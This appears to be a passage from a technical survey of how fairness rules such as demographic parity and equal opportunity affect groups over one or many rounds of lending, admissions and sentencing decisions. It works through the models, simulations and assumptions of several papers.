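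### The experiment on credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 American credit scores. They compared Black and non-Hispanic white consumers and used national demographic data to set the groups' shares at 18% and 82%. They kept the assumed gain of 75 points and loss of 150, and tried two lenders, one that loses 4 times as much on a default as it earns from repayment and one that loses 10 times as much.

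At a ratio of 4, profit maximisation and equal opportunity had similar effects on the Black group's mean score, and neither lowered it, but demographic parity did. For the white group, either fairness criterion mainly reduced the lender's profit. At a ratio of 10, none of the three policies caused active harm. The lender's break-even point is then 0.909, while the score's is still 0.667, so a profit-maximising lender refuses many more people who would gain from a loan on average. A criterion that raises approvals can therefore help the group more before it starts to harm it.

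The paper plots the cut-off scores behind these results. Valdrighi and colleagues, who used the same data with a loss ratio of 5, put the profit-maximising cut-offs at about 655 for Black applicants and 600 for white applicants. Both correspond to a break-even repayment probability of 0.833, but the scores differ because the two groups have different recorded repayment rates at a given score. As Valdrighi and colleagues gave more weight to equal approval rates, the cut-off fell for Black applicants and rose to 700 for white applicants.

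This gap between the groups conflicts with the theory, which assumes that people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. In the experiment, Liu and colleagues let repayment rates vary by group to match the data. They add that the gap could also arise because the scores measure creditworthiness differently in the two groups. Adjusting the scores would then restore a single repayment curve.

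The data also limit what the experiment can show. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked analysis from the documentation of a fairness software library, explains that they are summary statistics for each score and group, without individual records. The library's version covers 174,047 people in four racial or ethnic groups. A person counts as a defaulter after falling at least 90 days behind on any account, or after acquiring a public record item or a new collection account. "Repayment" in the experiment therefore means a person's record across all their debts. The lender's loans are hypothetical, so nobody observed a Black borrower's score falling because a bank had applied demographic parity.

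Researchers can even choose the population shares. Valdrighi and colleagues used the proportions in the data, 12% Black and 88% white. Over-lending under demographic parity costs the lender less as the disadvantaged group gets smaller, so this choice can affect whether the rule appears harmful. Liu published the code for the original figures in *delayedimpact*, so other researchers can rerun them with different values.

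### How much depends on the assumptions

The conclusion is weakest where it relies on the model's assumption that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused credit application may lower a real score, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, object that going without a loan could cause an applicant further financial trouble. Valdrighi and colleagues subtract 50 points for a refusal in their simulations.

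A penalty of that size reverses the ranking in the first example. If each refusal takes off 50 points, group A's mean falls by 29.5 points under profit maximisation, which refuses 80% of the group, but by only 10.75 under demographic parity, which refuses 20%. The best approval rate for A rises from 40% to 60%. Demographic parity becomes better for A than profit maximisation once a refusal takes off more than 18.75 points, an eighth of the loss assumed for a default. The guarantee that profit maximisation causes no active harm also fails. Liu and colleagues give a version of the model in which refusal affects applicants, and they note that their results carry over only if profit maximisation still does not lower the group's mean.

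The model also assumes that the lender knows the repayment probabilities. Creager and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that the lender knows these and the other quantities that drive the system. Repayment is the hardest to estimate because a lender sees it only for people who received loans. To test the effect of errors, they simulated a lender that follows equal opportunity but sets its cut-offs using one repayment curve for both groups instead of the correct curve for each. In a second test, the shared curve also determined who actually repaid. Over several rounds, the lender's profit changed little in either test, but the average score change in each group was more sensitive to the error, especially in the second test. A lender that monitors only its profits could therefore miss an error that greatly affects one of the groups.

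The case for fairness criteria is stronger when the lender systematically underestimates group A's scores, because profit maximisation then approves too few of its members. For example, an applicant whose probability of repaying is 0.85 but is estimated at 0.75 is refused a loan that would, on average, have earned the lender 0.25 and raised the applicant's score by 41 points. A rule that increases approvals partly corrects this error, and Liu and colleagues find that such underestimation narrows the range of cases in which the criteria cause harm.

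Another response is to measure the consequences instead of assuming a formula for them. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes using records of what happened to people after an earlier model's decisions to look for the most accurate new model that keeps a chosen measure of delayed harm within a limit. The method works without knowing the outcome function in advance, but it needs records of the outcomes.

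Using a single score raises a different problem, because someone decides how to set that score. Creager and colleagues simulated a credit bureau that raises every score below 600 to 600, which makes disadvantaged applicants look safer without changing their ability to repay. When the bank's cut-off for the disadvantaged group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse because more loans went to people who were unlikely to repay. The bank's expected profit was more sensitive to the change under demographic parity than under equal opportunity, because under demographic parity the bank lent to more of the applicants with inflated scores.

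Finally, the model covers only one round. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that designers usually know when they will next evaluate a system and perhaps replace it, and that over longer periods changes in the wider economy may matter more than the lender's choices. But a borrower whose score has changed may apply again under the same policy, so the effect over many rounds may differ from the effect of one.

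## What happens to group gaps when decisions repeat

Liu and colleagues followed two groups through a single round of lending. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) repeated the decisions until the groups stopped changing. They found that applying a fairness rule in every round can leave the groups closer together or further apart than maximising profit does, mainly because being accepted can make people more or less qualified later.

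### The equilibrium qualification rate

In this model, each person is either qualified or unqualified in a given round. For a lender, "qualified" means that the person would repay. As before, the lender goes by a score and approves everyone above a cut-off. Its decision then affects whether the person is qualified in the next round. Four probabilities describe this for each group:

| | Accepted | Refused |
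|---|---|---|
| Qualified now, and still qualified next round | T₁₁ | T₁₀ |
| Unqualified now, but qualified next round | T₀₁ | T₀₀ |

Let g₁ be the share of qualified people who stay qualified, averaged over those accepted and those refused, and let g₀ be the share of unqualified people who become qualified. If q is the group's qualification rate, then

qₜ₊₁ = g₁ qₜ + g₀ (1 − qₜ)

The rate stops changing when as many people lose their qualification as gain it, so that q(1 − g₁) = g₀(1 − q). Solving for q gives the equilibrium rate:

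q* = g₀ / (g₀ + 1 − g₁)

Suppose that each round 90% of qualified people stay qualified and 20% of unqualified people become qualified. The qualified share then settles at q* = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds. In a group of 300, that means 20 of the 200 qualified people become unqualified each round, and 20 of the 100 unqualified people become qualified. If only 80% of qualified people stay qualified, the share settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2), or one half.

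As long as g₀ and g₁ stay fixed, a group's starting point has no lasting effect, so two groups with the same g₀ and g₁ end up equal however far apart they began. With the first pair of figures, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by 30% each round. A group that starts at 20% reaches 34% after one round, 44% after two and 65% after ten.

### How the policy changes the equilibrium

The lender's decisions affect both figures, because g₁ and g₀ are weighted averages:

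g₁ = T₁₁ × (share of the qualified accepted) + T₁₀ × (share of the qualified refused)

g₀ = T₀₁ × (share of the unqualified accepted) + T₀₀ × (share of the unqualified refused)

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two effects of acceptance. It may give people resources or encouragement that help them become or remain qualified (the "leg-up" effect), or it may make them feel less need to make an effort ("lack of motivation"). Both can operate at once, and the balance depends on the setting.

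The example below uses invented probabilities. In the leg-up case, T₁₁ = 0.95, T₁₀ = 0.70, T₀₁ = 0.40 and T₀₀ = 0.15. The lack-of-motivation case swaps the figures for accepted and refused people.

| Share of the qualified accepted | Share of the unqualified accepted | Equilibrium rate, leg-up | Equilibrium rate, lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 33% | 89% |
| 40% | 4% | 44% | 72% |
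| 80% | 20% | 67% | 58% |
| 100% | 100% | 89% | 33% |

The third row of the leg-up case gives the 90% and 20% used earlier. A stricter lender lowers the equilibrium rate in the leg-up case and raises it in the other case.

No policy can move this group's rate outside the range from 33% to 89% shown in the first and last rows. Zhang and colleagues prove that if two groups' ranges do not overlap, no threshold policy can bring them to the same rate, even with a separate cut-off for each group. Equalizing the rates then requires changing the transition probabilities. Raising any of the four always raises the equilibrium rate. If advice to refused applicants raised T₀₀ from 0.15 to 0.25 in the leg-up case, the rate in the third row would rise from 67% to 74%.

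In the full model, the lender resets its cut-offs every round. When more of a group is qualified, an applicant from that group with a given score is more likely to be qualified, so the lender lowers the group's cut-off. In the leg-up case, the lower cut-off reinforces the improvement, and a group may have one equilibrium with a high qualification rate and another with a low one. In the lack-of-motivation case, the lower cut-off counteracts the improvement, and the rate can overshoot and then oscillate. The parity results below apply to populations with exactly one equilibrium, which is guaranteed if decisions affect qualification weakly enough.

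### What parity does to the long-run gap

A gap can persist because the groups respond differently to decisions, even if equally qualified people have the same scores. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, richer college applicants can afford to put more into improving their test scores after a rejection. Fewer members of the poorer group are qualified at equilibrium, so a college that maximises its own utility requires a higher score from them. Both demographic parity and equal opportunity lower the cut-off for this group and raise it for the other.

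If the leg-up effect dominates, the change narrows the long-run gap. If lack of motivation dominates, the change widens it. The disadvantaged group stays behind in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also simulated 18 populations with randomly chosen transition probabilities, nine of each kind. Averaging their results gives these long-run gaps in qualification rates, in percentage points:

| | Maximum profit | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
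|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up dominates | 28.8 | 26.0 | 23.2 |
| Lack of motivation dominates | 18.5 | 20.4 | 23.7 |

All 18 populations moved in the direction the theory predicts, and demographic parity always had the larger effect, but the size of the effect varied a lot. In one leg-up population, demographic parity cut the gap from 61.3 points to 36.1, and in another only from 18.2 to 17.7.

A gap can also persist because scores relate to qualification differently in each group, even if both groups respond to decisions in the same way. Suppose qualified people have the same scores in both groups, but unqualified people score lower in group A than in group B. The lender then approves more of B's unqualified members by mistake. If loans help people, these mistakes benefit B, and A falls behind. Zhang and colleagues prove that equal opportunity always narrows this gap if the lender gains enough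 from a good loan relative to what it loses on a bad one. Demographic parity either narrows the gap or puts A ahead. In all nine simulated populations of this type, demographic parity left a gap of less than 0.2 points, and A was ahead in five. The largest gap fell from 26.4 points under profit maximisation to 17.4 under equal opportunity and 0.2 under demographic parity.

Imposing parity can do harm if the groups would have become equal without it. When the groups' scores differ but their responses happen to offset the difference, either fairness rule creates a gap. Zhang and colleagues consider such natural equality rare.

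### The experiments on credit and reoffending data

Zhang and colleagues applied the model to lending using the American credit scores from 2003, often called the FICO data. The Black group made up 12% of their population and started with a repayment rate of 34%, compared with 76% for the white group. They assumed that the leg-up effect dominates, citing research on group lending in which training and leadership improved repayment. They fixed T₀₀ at 0.1 and T₁₁ at 0.9 and varied the other two probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

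When both groups had the same transition probabilities, demographic parity generally brought them to nearly equal repayment rates. Equal opportunity was less reliable. It could also equalise the groups if refused applicants who could have repaid were likely to remain able to repay. If they were unlikely to, it increased inequality as T₀₁ rose.

In a second version, Zhang and colleagues gave the Black group lower transition probabilities, and the gap grew. Much of this gap comes from the probabilities they chose. At the lowest values they tried for each group, the formula for q* gives 67% for the Black group and 82% for the white group even if the bank approves everybody. Only the starting rates and score distributions come from data.

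Their second experiment used records of 5,278 people from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Here "qualified" means the person reoffends, and a positive decision means prison. The initial reoffending rates were 52.3% for Black defendants and 39.1% for white defendants. The experiment applied one prediction model to the whole population and varied the predicted risk above which a person goes to prison. It did not test either parity rule.

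Lowering this cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced long-run reoffending in all five settings that Zhang and colleagues list, in one case from 30.6% to 15.6%. These settings assume that prison makes people less likely to reoffend. Under the opposite assumption, lowering the cut-off reduced reoffending in only 1% of cases, while raising it to 0.8 did so in 99%. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about which prison policy works. It also shows that the reoffending rate may never settle. When prison reduced reoffending, the rate oscillated in 29% of the settings at the standard cut-off, because rounds with many prison sentences led to rounds with few, and vice versa.

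### A hundred steps of lending

D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the lending model of Liu and colleagues to many rounds. They used ML-fairness-gym, a free toolkit for simulating how a population changes in response to a program's decisions. Srinivasan (2020) describes the results in *ML-fairness-gym*. The simulation compared two banks, one that set its cut-offs to maximise profit and one that did so subject to equal opportunity. Both lent for 100 steps to two groups with different initial scores, and borrowers could reapply.

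The equal opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximising bank did, and it lent too freely. The group's scores fell further than the other group's, and the gap between them ended up wider than under profit maximisation. But the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. Srinivasan notes that either bank could count as better for the group, depending on whether its welfare is measured by loans or credit scores.

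Equalizing opportunity at each step also did not equalize it over the whole period. This is the pooling effect described earlier, but here the lending itself can cause it. A group whose scores are falling has fewer members who would repay in later rounds, so it benefits less if the bank becomes more generous.

The wider score gap seems to conflict with the FICO experiment, in which parity usually helped. The results differ because a loan in the FICO experiment never makes an unqualified person less likely to qualify later, whereas in the Google simulation that person probably defaults and ends up with a lower score. The Google simulation is roughly a mixed case, in which acceptance helps the qualified and harms the unqualified. Zhang and colleagues could not establish a general effect of parity in mixed cases, where small changes in the probabilities may reverse the result.

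A version of the earlier example shows why. It keeps T₁₁ = 0.95 and T₁₀ = 0.70 from the leg-up case but sets T₀₁ = 0.15 and T₀₀ = 0.40. The equilibrium rate is 57% if the lender refuses everybody, 75% if it approves everybody, and 78% if it approves 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified. As in the one-round model, more lending raises the rate up to a point and then lowers it.

These simulations also assume that people keep applying however the lender treats them. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* (Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues) simulates borrowers who drop out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fare. Demographic parity and equal opportunity reduced the immediate gap between groups in how many borrowers stayed, but did not guarantee fairness in the long run.

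### Affirmative action that levels up or down

Demographic parity does better in the long run in some models. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) worked out the conditions for this most fully in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*. They consider an institution that can see who is qualified. Without a fairness constraint, it accepts all the qualified applicants and nobody else. Under affirmative action, which they define as demographic parity, it must accept the same share of each group.

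Suppose that 60% of group B and 40% of group A are qualified. The institution can accept 40% of each group and turn away a third of B's qualified members, which Mouzannar and colleagues call under-acceptance. Or it can accept 60% of each group, including a third of A's unqualified members, which is over-acceptance. The more profitable option depends on the payoffs and the sizes of the groups. The lender in the running example chooses over-acceptance only if group B makes up at least 80% of the population.

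People in both groups then respond in the same way to their own group's acceptance rates. The more realistic version of the model has several equilibria. Suppose that a group with more than half of its members qualified climbs towards 80% qualified, while a group below half sinks towards 30%. Without affirmative action, group B reaches 80% and group A falls to 30%.

Under-acceptance makes the groups equal by levelling down, as long as qualified people are at least as likely as unqualified people to be qualified in the next round. The institution still accepts all of A's qualified members and none of the others, so A falls to 30% as before, and B ends up at 30% too. The institution's long-run utility is no higher than without the rule, and may be lower.

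Over-acceptance leaves B on its path to 80%. If A catches up, both groups end at the higher rate and the institution does at least as well in the long run as it would have without the rule. But A could instead settle at a low rate, because accepting unqualified people might help them qualify or might discourage the group. Mouzannar and colleagues relate this to the American debate over the "mismatch hypothesis", which holds that admitting unprepared students reduces the number who become qualified. In their model, either side can be right, depending on whether the groups converge.

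In populations that would become equal without any rule, under-acceptance preserves equality but somewhat reduces the institution's utility. Over-acceptance may prevent equality, but if the groups still converge fast enough, the institution's total utility can be higher than without the rule.

By a rough calculation with the running example's payoffs, over-acceptance pays off only if it closes the gap more than five times as fast as it would otherwise close. This assumes that the gap closes at a steady rate and that later rounds count as much as early ones. While the gap lasts, each qualified person that A lacks relative to B costs the lender 1 per round in lost profit. Under over-acceptance, the lender also loses 4 on a bad loan for each missing person, which brings the cost to 5. Mouzannar and colleagues' formal condition is stricter.

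### A hiring rule that becomes unnecessary

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, propose applying parity only at the point of entry. In their model, the same spread of ability exists in both groups, but members of the group with the worse reputation find education more costly. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done well at work. The process runs as follows:

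1. Workers decide how much to invest in education by comparing its cost with the wage they expect.
2. Firms hire into a temporary labour market, where they must take workers from each group in proportion to its share of the population.
3. Workers later move to a permanent market, where firms hire on each person's record and no group rule applies.
4. Workers who do well improve their group's reputation, which lowers the cost of education for the next generation.

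Under these assumptions, there is a single stable state in which both groups have the same reputation. The rule restricts firms less and less as the groups converge, and it eventually has no effect because firms would hire in equal proportions anyway.

Using one educational standard for everybody does not produce this result. Talented members of the disadvantaged group still face higher costs, so fewer of them reach the standard, which keeps the group's reputation low and its costs high. Hu and Chen prove that if firms want more skilled workers than they can find, the equal state leaves some workers better off than the final state under group-blind hiring, and none worse off. This compares only the final states, so it leaves out workers from the favoured group who lose places because of the rule before the equal state is reached.

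The result also depends on the groups having equal ability and on a strong link between a group's success and its members' costs. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, Hu and Chen describe a leg-up that passes from one generation to the next.

### What decides whether the gap narrows

The crucial fact is what acceptance does to the people whose decisions the parity rule changes. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, if an applicant is qualified with probability γ, approving instead of refusing that person changes the chance of being qualified next round by

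γ (T₁₁ − T₁₀) + (1 − γ)(T₀₁ − T₀₀)

If this is positive for the extra people approved in the disadvantaged group, the rule raises that group's long-run rate. It is positive for everyone in the leg-up case and negative for everyone in the lack-of-motivation case. In the mixed example above, the two differences are +0.25 and −0.25, so approval helps on average only if γ is above one half. If bad loans did twice as much damage, γ would have to be above two thirds.

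Group sizes and the lender's payoffs matter because they determine who the extra borrowers are. Zhang and colleagues show that under demographic parity, the average of the repayment probabilities at the two groups' cut-offs, weighted by group size, equals the lender's break-even probability, which is 0.80 in the running example. Suppose the probability at group B's cut-off is 0.87. If group A is half the population, the probability at its cut-off is 0.73, and the extra loans help A in the mixed example. If A is 15% of the population, the probability is 0.40, and the last loans made to A do harm.

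If the rule raises group B's cut-off and loans help people, B's rate falls, so the gap can narrow without any benefit to group A. When there are several equilibria, the starting rates also matter, because a temporary rule may be enough to move a group from the low equilibrium to the high one.

Little of this information is available in practice. A lender can estimate T₁₁ and T₀₁ by following its own borrowers, but T₁₀ and T₀₀ describe people it turned away. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all four can be extremely hard to measure, and that in some cases small changes in them alter the conclusion.

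## Whether the cost of fairness shrinks over a longer horizon

Lending to a disadvantaged group can lose money at first and earn it back later, so the cost of fairness may depend on how many rounds of profit are counted. Jabbari and Wang study this in a model close to that of Liu and colleagues. Their fairness rule caps the gap between the groups' mean scores at α. They prove that this rule can cost the lender almost all of its profit in a single round. Under much stronger assumptions, they also prove that the cost can become small or disappear over many rounds.

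### Four kinds of applicant

Jabbari and Wang sort applicants by whether the lender expects to profit from a loan and whether the loan would raise the applicant's score on average.

| Category | Lender's expected profit | Expected change in score | Repayment probability in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | Zero or more | Zero or more | 0.80 and above |
| Extractive candidates | Zero or more | Negative | None |
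| Investment candidates | Negative | Zero or more | 0.667 to 0.80 |
| Unprofitable and degrading | Negative | Negative | Below 0.667 |

Jabbari and Wang assume, as Liu and colleagues did, that the lender's break-even point is at least as high as the score's, so there are no extractive candidates. A myopic lender then approves only the applicants who are both profitable and improving. The long-run results depend on what happens when a lender also approves the investment candidates.

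### Why one round can cost almost everything

Suppose the groups are equally large, everyone in group B always repays, and everyone in group A has a very slightly lower score and repays with probability 0.667. Such a steep rise in repayment is extreme, but the model allows it. A loan to a member of B earns 1 and adds 75 points. A loan to a member of A loses 0.67 on average and leaves A's average score unchanged. The lender therefore cannot raise A's average score, and every loan to B widens the gap.

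If the lender approves a share π of group B, the gap grows by 75π points, so an allowed gap of α points limits π to at most α/75. If α is 15, the lender can approve 20% of B, and the price of fairness is 80%. If α is 3, it can approve 4%, and the price of fairness is 96%. As α approaches 0, the price of fairness approaches 100%.

The proof by Jabbari and Wang has the same structure but places group A at the lender's break-even point. With the payoffs they print, loans to A would raise its mean slightly at no cost to the lender, so the price would level off at about 95%. Placing A at the score's break-even point, as above, prevents this.

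In this example no member of one group has the same score as any member of the other. But the price can also be high when the groups are almost identical. Suppose that 99% of each group have the same low score and that the lender refuses all of them, while the remaining 1% differ as before. The lender's whole profit comes from 1% of group B, and approving all of those people raises B's mean by 0.75 points. With an allowed gap of 0.15 points, the lender can approve only a fifth of them, and the price is again 80%. (The theorem rules out loans to unprofitable and degrading applicants, which the lender could otherwise use to pull B's mean back down.)

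Similarity between the groups still helps the lender. In the second example the price is zero once the allowed gap reaches 0.75 points, whereas in the first the gap has to reach 75 points. The theorem gives the price as 1 − O(α), meaning that it falls short of 1 by at most a constant times α. That constant, which the notation hides, grows as the groups become more alike.

Jabbari and Wang also give conditions for a lower price of fairness in one round. Roughly, group A must supply a reasonable share of the profitable loans, and lending to A must raise the group's mean enough to bring the gap within α. At best, their bound guarantees only that the price stays below about 88%.

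They then computed the one-round price on two datasets. In the synthetic one, scores run from 0 to 100, the group means are 80 and 60, and both groups have a variance of 30. The better-off group makes up 70% of the population, and the probability of repaying rises linearly with the score. The other is the FICO data, with Black and white consumers as the groups. The price fell to zero at a smaller α on the synthetic data than on the FICO data. The paper gives no payoffs for the FICO test, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the score distributions.

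### A loan that pays in the second round

In the running example, a loan to someone who repays with probability 0.75 loses 0.25 on average. Suppose that repaying it lifts the borrower's probability to 0.90. The next loan then earns 0.50. But the lender makes that second loan only if the borrower repaid the first, so in advance it is worth 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375. With a discount factor of γ, the first loan pays if

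0.375γ > 0.25

so the lender must weight the next round at more than two thirds of the present one.

More rounds make the first loan easier to justify. If the borrower's repayment probability stayed at 0.90 for good after one repayment, any γ above 0.4 would be enough. With a smaller improvement, to 0.85, the second loan would have an expected value of only 0.19 before the first was made, and the lender could not recover its loss in two rounds even without discounting. It also could not do so with an applicant who starts at 0.70 and would rise to 0.90, because the first loan loses 0.50 on average and the second is worth only 0.35.

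All of these people are investment candidates, since a loan would raise their scores on average. A lender therefore can't tell from the category whether it will get its money back.

### Investment policies over many rounds

Scores in the model have a maximum. If a lender keeps approving people whose scores rise on average, most of them eventually reach that maximum, where they are most profitable. The lender bears the cost of their climb once and earns the full profit in every later round. If the climb costs as much as 20 rounds of full profit, that is 20% of the full profit over 100 rounds but 2% over 1,000. The gap between the groups also narrows, because members of both reach the same maximum.

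A patient lender would make these loans even without a fairness rule, so the rule requires little change in its decisions. This is the main reason fairness reduces utility less over a longer horizon.

An early default caused by bad luck can turn an investment candidate into someone no lender in the model will approve, which complicates the argument. Jabbari and Wang address this in two versions of the model.

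In the first version, a borrower's score changes after every loan, and the lender keeps approving people from either group for as long as they have never defaulted. Besides ruling out loans to unprofitable and degrading applicants, the theorem requires that:

- part of group B's lead, more than some amount β, comes from people in the first and third rows of the table above (the "eligible" people);
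- eligible people almost never default, with a probability of at most β divided by a large multiple of the maximum score;
- each repayment cuts a borrower's default probability to a third or less, and people at the maximum score never default.

The gap then eventually shrinks by at least β/2 with probability at least 99%. The price of fairness approaches a level proportional to the highest default probability among eligible people.

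In the second version, the lender makes several loans to each person before changing their score by the average result. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, so the lender can approve all eligible people, and the price of fairness goes to zero without the strict limits on default. But the number of loans must be at least 5(C⁺ + |C⁻|) log T, where C⁺ is the score gain from repayment, |C⁻| the loss from default and T the number of rounds. For a gain of 2 points, a loss of 10 and 100 rounds, each person would need at least 277 loans before every score change. This might be realistic for a platform that assigns many small jobs, but not for ordinary lending.

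### The simulation with a million people

Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds and averaged the results of five runs. The groups had mean scores of 90 and 70, with the same variance and population shares as in the one-round test. They compared four policies:

- a myopic policy;
- an investment policy, which maximises expected score growth;
- a threshold policy that maximises profit while keeping the expected gap within α = 0.01;
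- a policy that forces the expected gap to zero in every round.

The investment policy was effective at reducing the gap and earned more than the other three policies. It did so even though the probability of repayment rose linearly with the score, which violates the requirement that each success cut the default probability to a third of its previous value.

The printed payoffs appear to contain an error. The lender gains 2 if the borrower repays and loses 2 on default, while the borrower's score rises by 2 or falls by 14. The lender would then break even at a repayment probability of 0.5, but the borrower's score would be expected to fall at any probability below 0.875. This contradicts the paper's assumption that there are no extractive candidates, and an investment policy would refuse nearly everyone in the disadvantaged group. If the two losses are swapped, the assumption holds and the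 reported results make sense.

By a rough calculation with the swapped values, the lender loses 2.8 on its first loan to a borrower with a score of 70, and the borrower's score rises by 0.8 points on average. The average such borrower needs about 16 rounds to reach 87.5, the score at which the lender breaks even. By then the lender has lost about 26, which equals 13 rounds of profit on a borrower who always repays. It needs more than 30 rounds in total to recover the money, so a simulation of 20 rounds would have shown investment in these borrowers as a loss.

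### College admissions with a changing bias

A second model supports a similar conclusion without imposing any fairness rule. *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) describes a college that admits 15% of its applicants each round and wants as many successful students as possible. Applicants come from two groups with the same spread of ability, from 0 to 1. In the advantaged group, a student's chance of success equals their ability. In the disadvantaged group, which makes up 30% of applicants, it equals ability times a bias factor s, which runs from 0.7 to 1 (no bias) in the main experiments.

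Admissions affect the next value of s. In the simplest case, called representation dynamics, role models matter:

next s = 0.7 + 0.3 × (admission rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ overall admission rate)

with s capped at 1. Suppose that 1,000 people apply when s = 0.7. These formulas then give the following results for a myopic college and for one that admits 15% of each group:

| | Disadvantaged students admitted | Successful students this round | Next s | Successful students next round |
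|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic college | 0 | 134 | 0.7 | 134 |
| Equal admission rates | 45 | 126 | 1 | 139 |

The myopic college admits nobody from the disadvantaged group, so the bias never changes. Compared with the myopic college, equal admission produces about 8 fewer successful students in the first round and about 5 more in each later round, so its total is higher after two more rounds.

Segal and colleagues computed the best policy for a range of discount factors and measured fairness by the bias factor that results from each decision. Over one round, policies with higher discount factors had lower utility and higher fairness, but over 150 rounds both utility and fairness rose with the discount factor. Segal and colleagues conclude that the real trade-off is between utility and the length of time over which the college measures it. However, the differences in utility were only a few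 per cent. Part of the rise over 150 rounds comes from the measurement, because a higher discount factor gives more weight to later rounds, when bias is lower.

An earlier version of the work, *Policy Fairness in Sequential Allocations under Bias Dynamics* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), attributes the alignment to the starting point, where past bias has kept talented people from succeeding. A college that reduces the bias therefore gets better students.

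The result also held under relative success dynamics, in which bias falls when admitted students from the disadvantaged group do as well as the others. But here the patient college sets a *higher* admission standard for the disadvantaged group, so that those it admits are more likely to succeed. This policy improves both long-term fairness and utility but reduces short-term fairness. Segal and colleagues accept that people might consider a higher standard unfair whatever its later effects.

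A college would not usually know how bias responds to its decisions. In a further experiment, the college had to learn this over 500 rounds, using a low discount factor of 0.2. In each round it drew one or more plausible versions of the dynamics from what it had learned so far, then planned for a single version, for the average of several, or for the worst of several. Averaging usually worked best, but the methods ranked differently on utility than on fairness. Under representation dynamics, one of the two worst-case policies had the best fairness result and the other the worst. A short-sighted college that picks the learning method with the highest utility may therefore get a less fair one.

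### Borrowers who default

The weakest point of Jabbari and Wang's optimistic conclusion is its reliance on low default rates. Their first investment policy drops anyone who defaults once, which matters little if almost nobody defaults. Suppose instead that eligible people start with a default probability of 25% in group A and 5% in group B, and that each repayment cuts a borrower's probability to a third of its previous value. About 34% of A's borrowers would then eventually default and lose access to credit, compared with 7% of B's, so the policy itself would create a large gap between the groups. This objection follows from the assumptions, but there is published evidence on how realistic low default rates are.

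*The Difficulties of Financial Inclusion via Large Banks* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2019) examines a Mexican credit card for people with little or no credit history. Over 26 months, 19% of the cardholders defaulted, although the bank had sampled only customers who had made at least the minimum payment in each of the previous six months. The published version, *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), reports a default rate of 36% for customers who had been with the bank for 6 to 11 months and 18% for those who had been there for at least two years.

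These rates are far from the near-certain repayment that the theorem requires, although they are not default probabilities for single loans and the bank was not trying to make two groups equal. The lower rate among established customers could mean that borrowers become more reliable with experience, which an investment policy depends on. It could also mean that the riskiest customers had already defaulted and left.

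### What happens at the top of the scale

The theorem also requires that people with the maximum score never default. If they had even a 1% chance of defaulting in each round, only 37% of them would go 100 rounds without a default, so a lender that drops people after one default would lose most of its best customers. Approving people by their current score, as in the simulation, avoids this problem.

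Some defaults have little to do with how reliable the borrower is, since even a borrower with a high score can lose a job. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that losing a job raised the probability of default by 7.6 percentage points over the next 18 months, and 43% of the formally employed cardholders lost a job during the study.

It also follows from the assumptions that the gap closes largely because scores have a maximum. Suppose that everyone repays and that group B starts 100 points ahead. Without a maximum, both groups gain 75 points per round and the gap stays at 100, whereas with one, B stops rising and A catches up. The result may therefore hold for credit scores but fail for wealth, which has no upper limit.

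### People the lender never approves

No lender in the model approves unprofitable and degrading applicants, so their scores never change. Suppose they make up 30% of group A and 10% of group B and have an average score of 40 out of 100, while the eligible members average 80 in A and 85 in B.

| | Mean of A | Mean of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 68 | 80.5 | 12.5 |
| After all eligible people reach 100 | 82 | 94 | 12 |

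Both groups improve, but the gap hardly moves. Approval rates also stay at 70% and 90%, so demographic parity fails in every round.

The example contradicts the theorem for the first version of the model. Eligible people contribute 56 points to A's mean at the start and 76.5 to B's, so β can be 20, and under the theorem the gap should shrink by at least 10 points. The proof wrongly assumes that eligible people contribute equally to both means once they reach the maximum, which is true only if the same share of each group is eligible.

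Jabbari and Wang's result on the price of fairness also depends on a condition. In the first version, the allowed gap α must be at least β plus the excluded people's contribution to their group's mean, using the group where that contribution is larger. In this example the contribution is 12 points, so even a β of 1 requires an allowed gap of at least 13 points, more than the initial gap of 12.5. The theorem therefore doesn't cover stricter rules, where the price of fairness would matter most.

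The simulation could not reveal this problem because, with the swapped payoffs, only people with scores below 50 are unprofitable and degrading, and almost nobody in either group started that low.

### Rivals and early losses

Jabbari and Wang model a single lender, which keeps every borrower it has helped to improve. If the borrower in the two-round example instead stays with the lender with probability s after repaying, the first loan pays only if γ × s is above two thirds. At γ = 0.9, the lender needs at least a 74% chance of keeping the borrower. Economists have likewise long argued that a bank has less reason to accept early losses on a risky borrower if a rival bank can later offer that borrower a cheaper loan.

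Competition can also undo the effect on the disadvantaged group. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues, 2024) shows this for colleges that choose in order of prestige from one pool of applicants. Each college weighs applicants' scores against a target share for the under-represented group. If each admitted applicant encourages similar people to apply, and scores have the same distribution in both groups, the under-represented group's share of applicants reaches the target.

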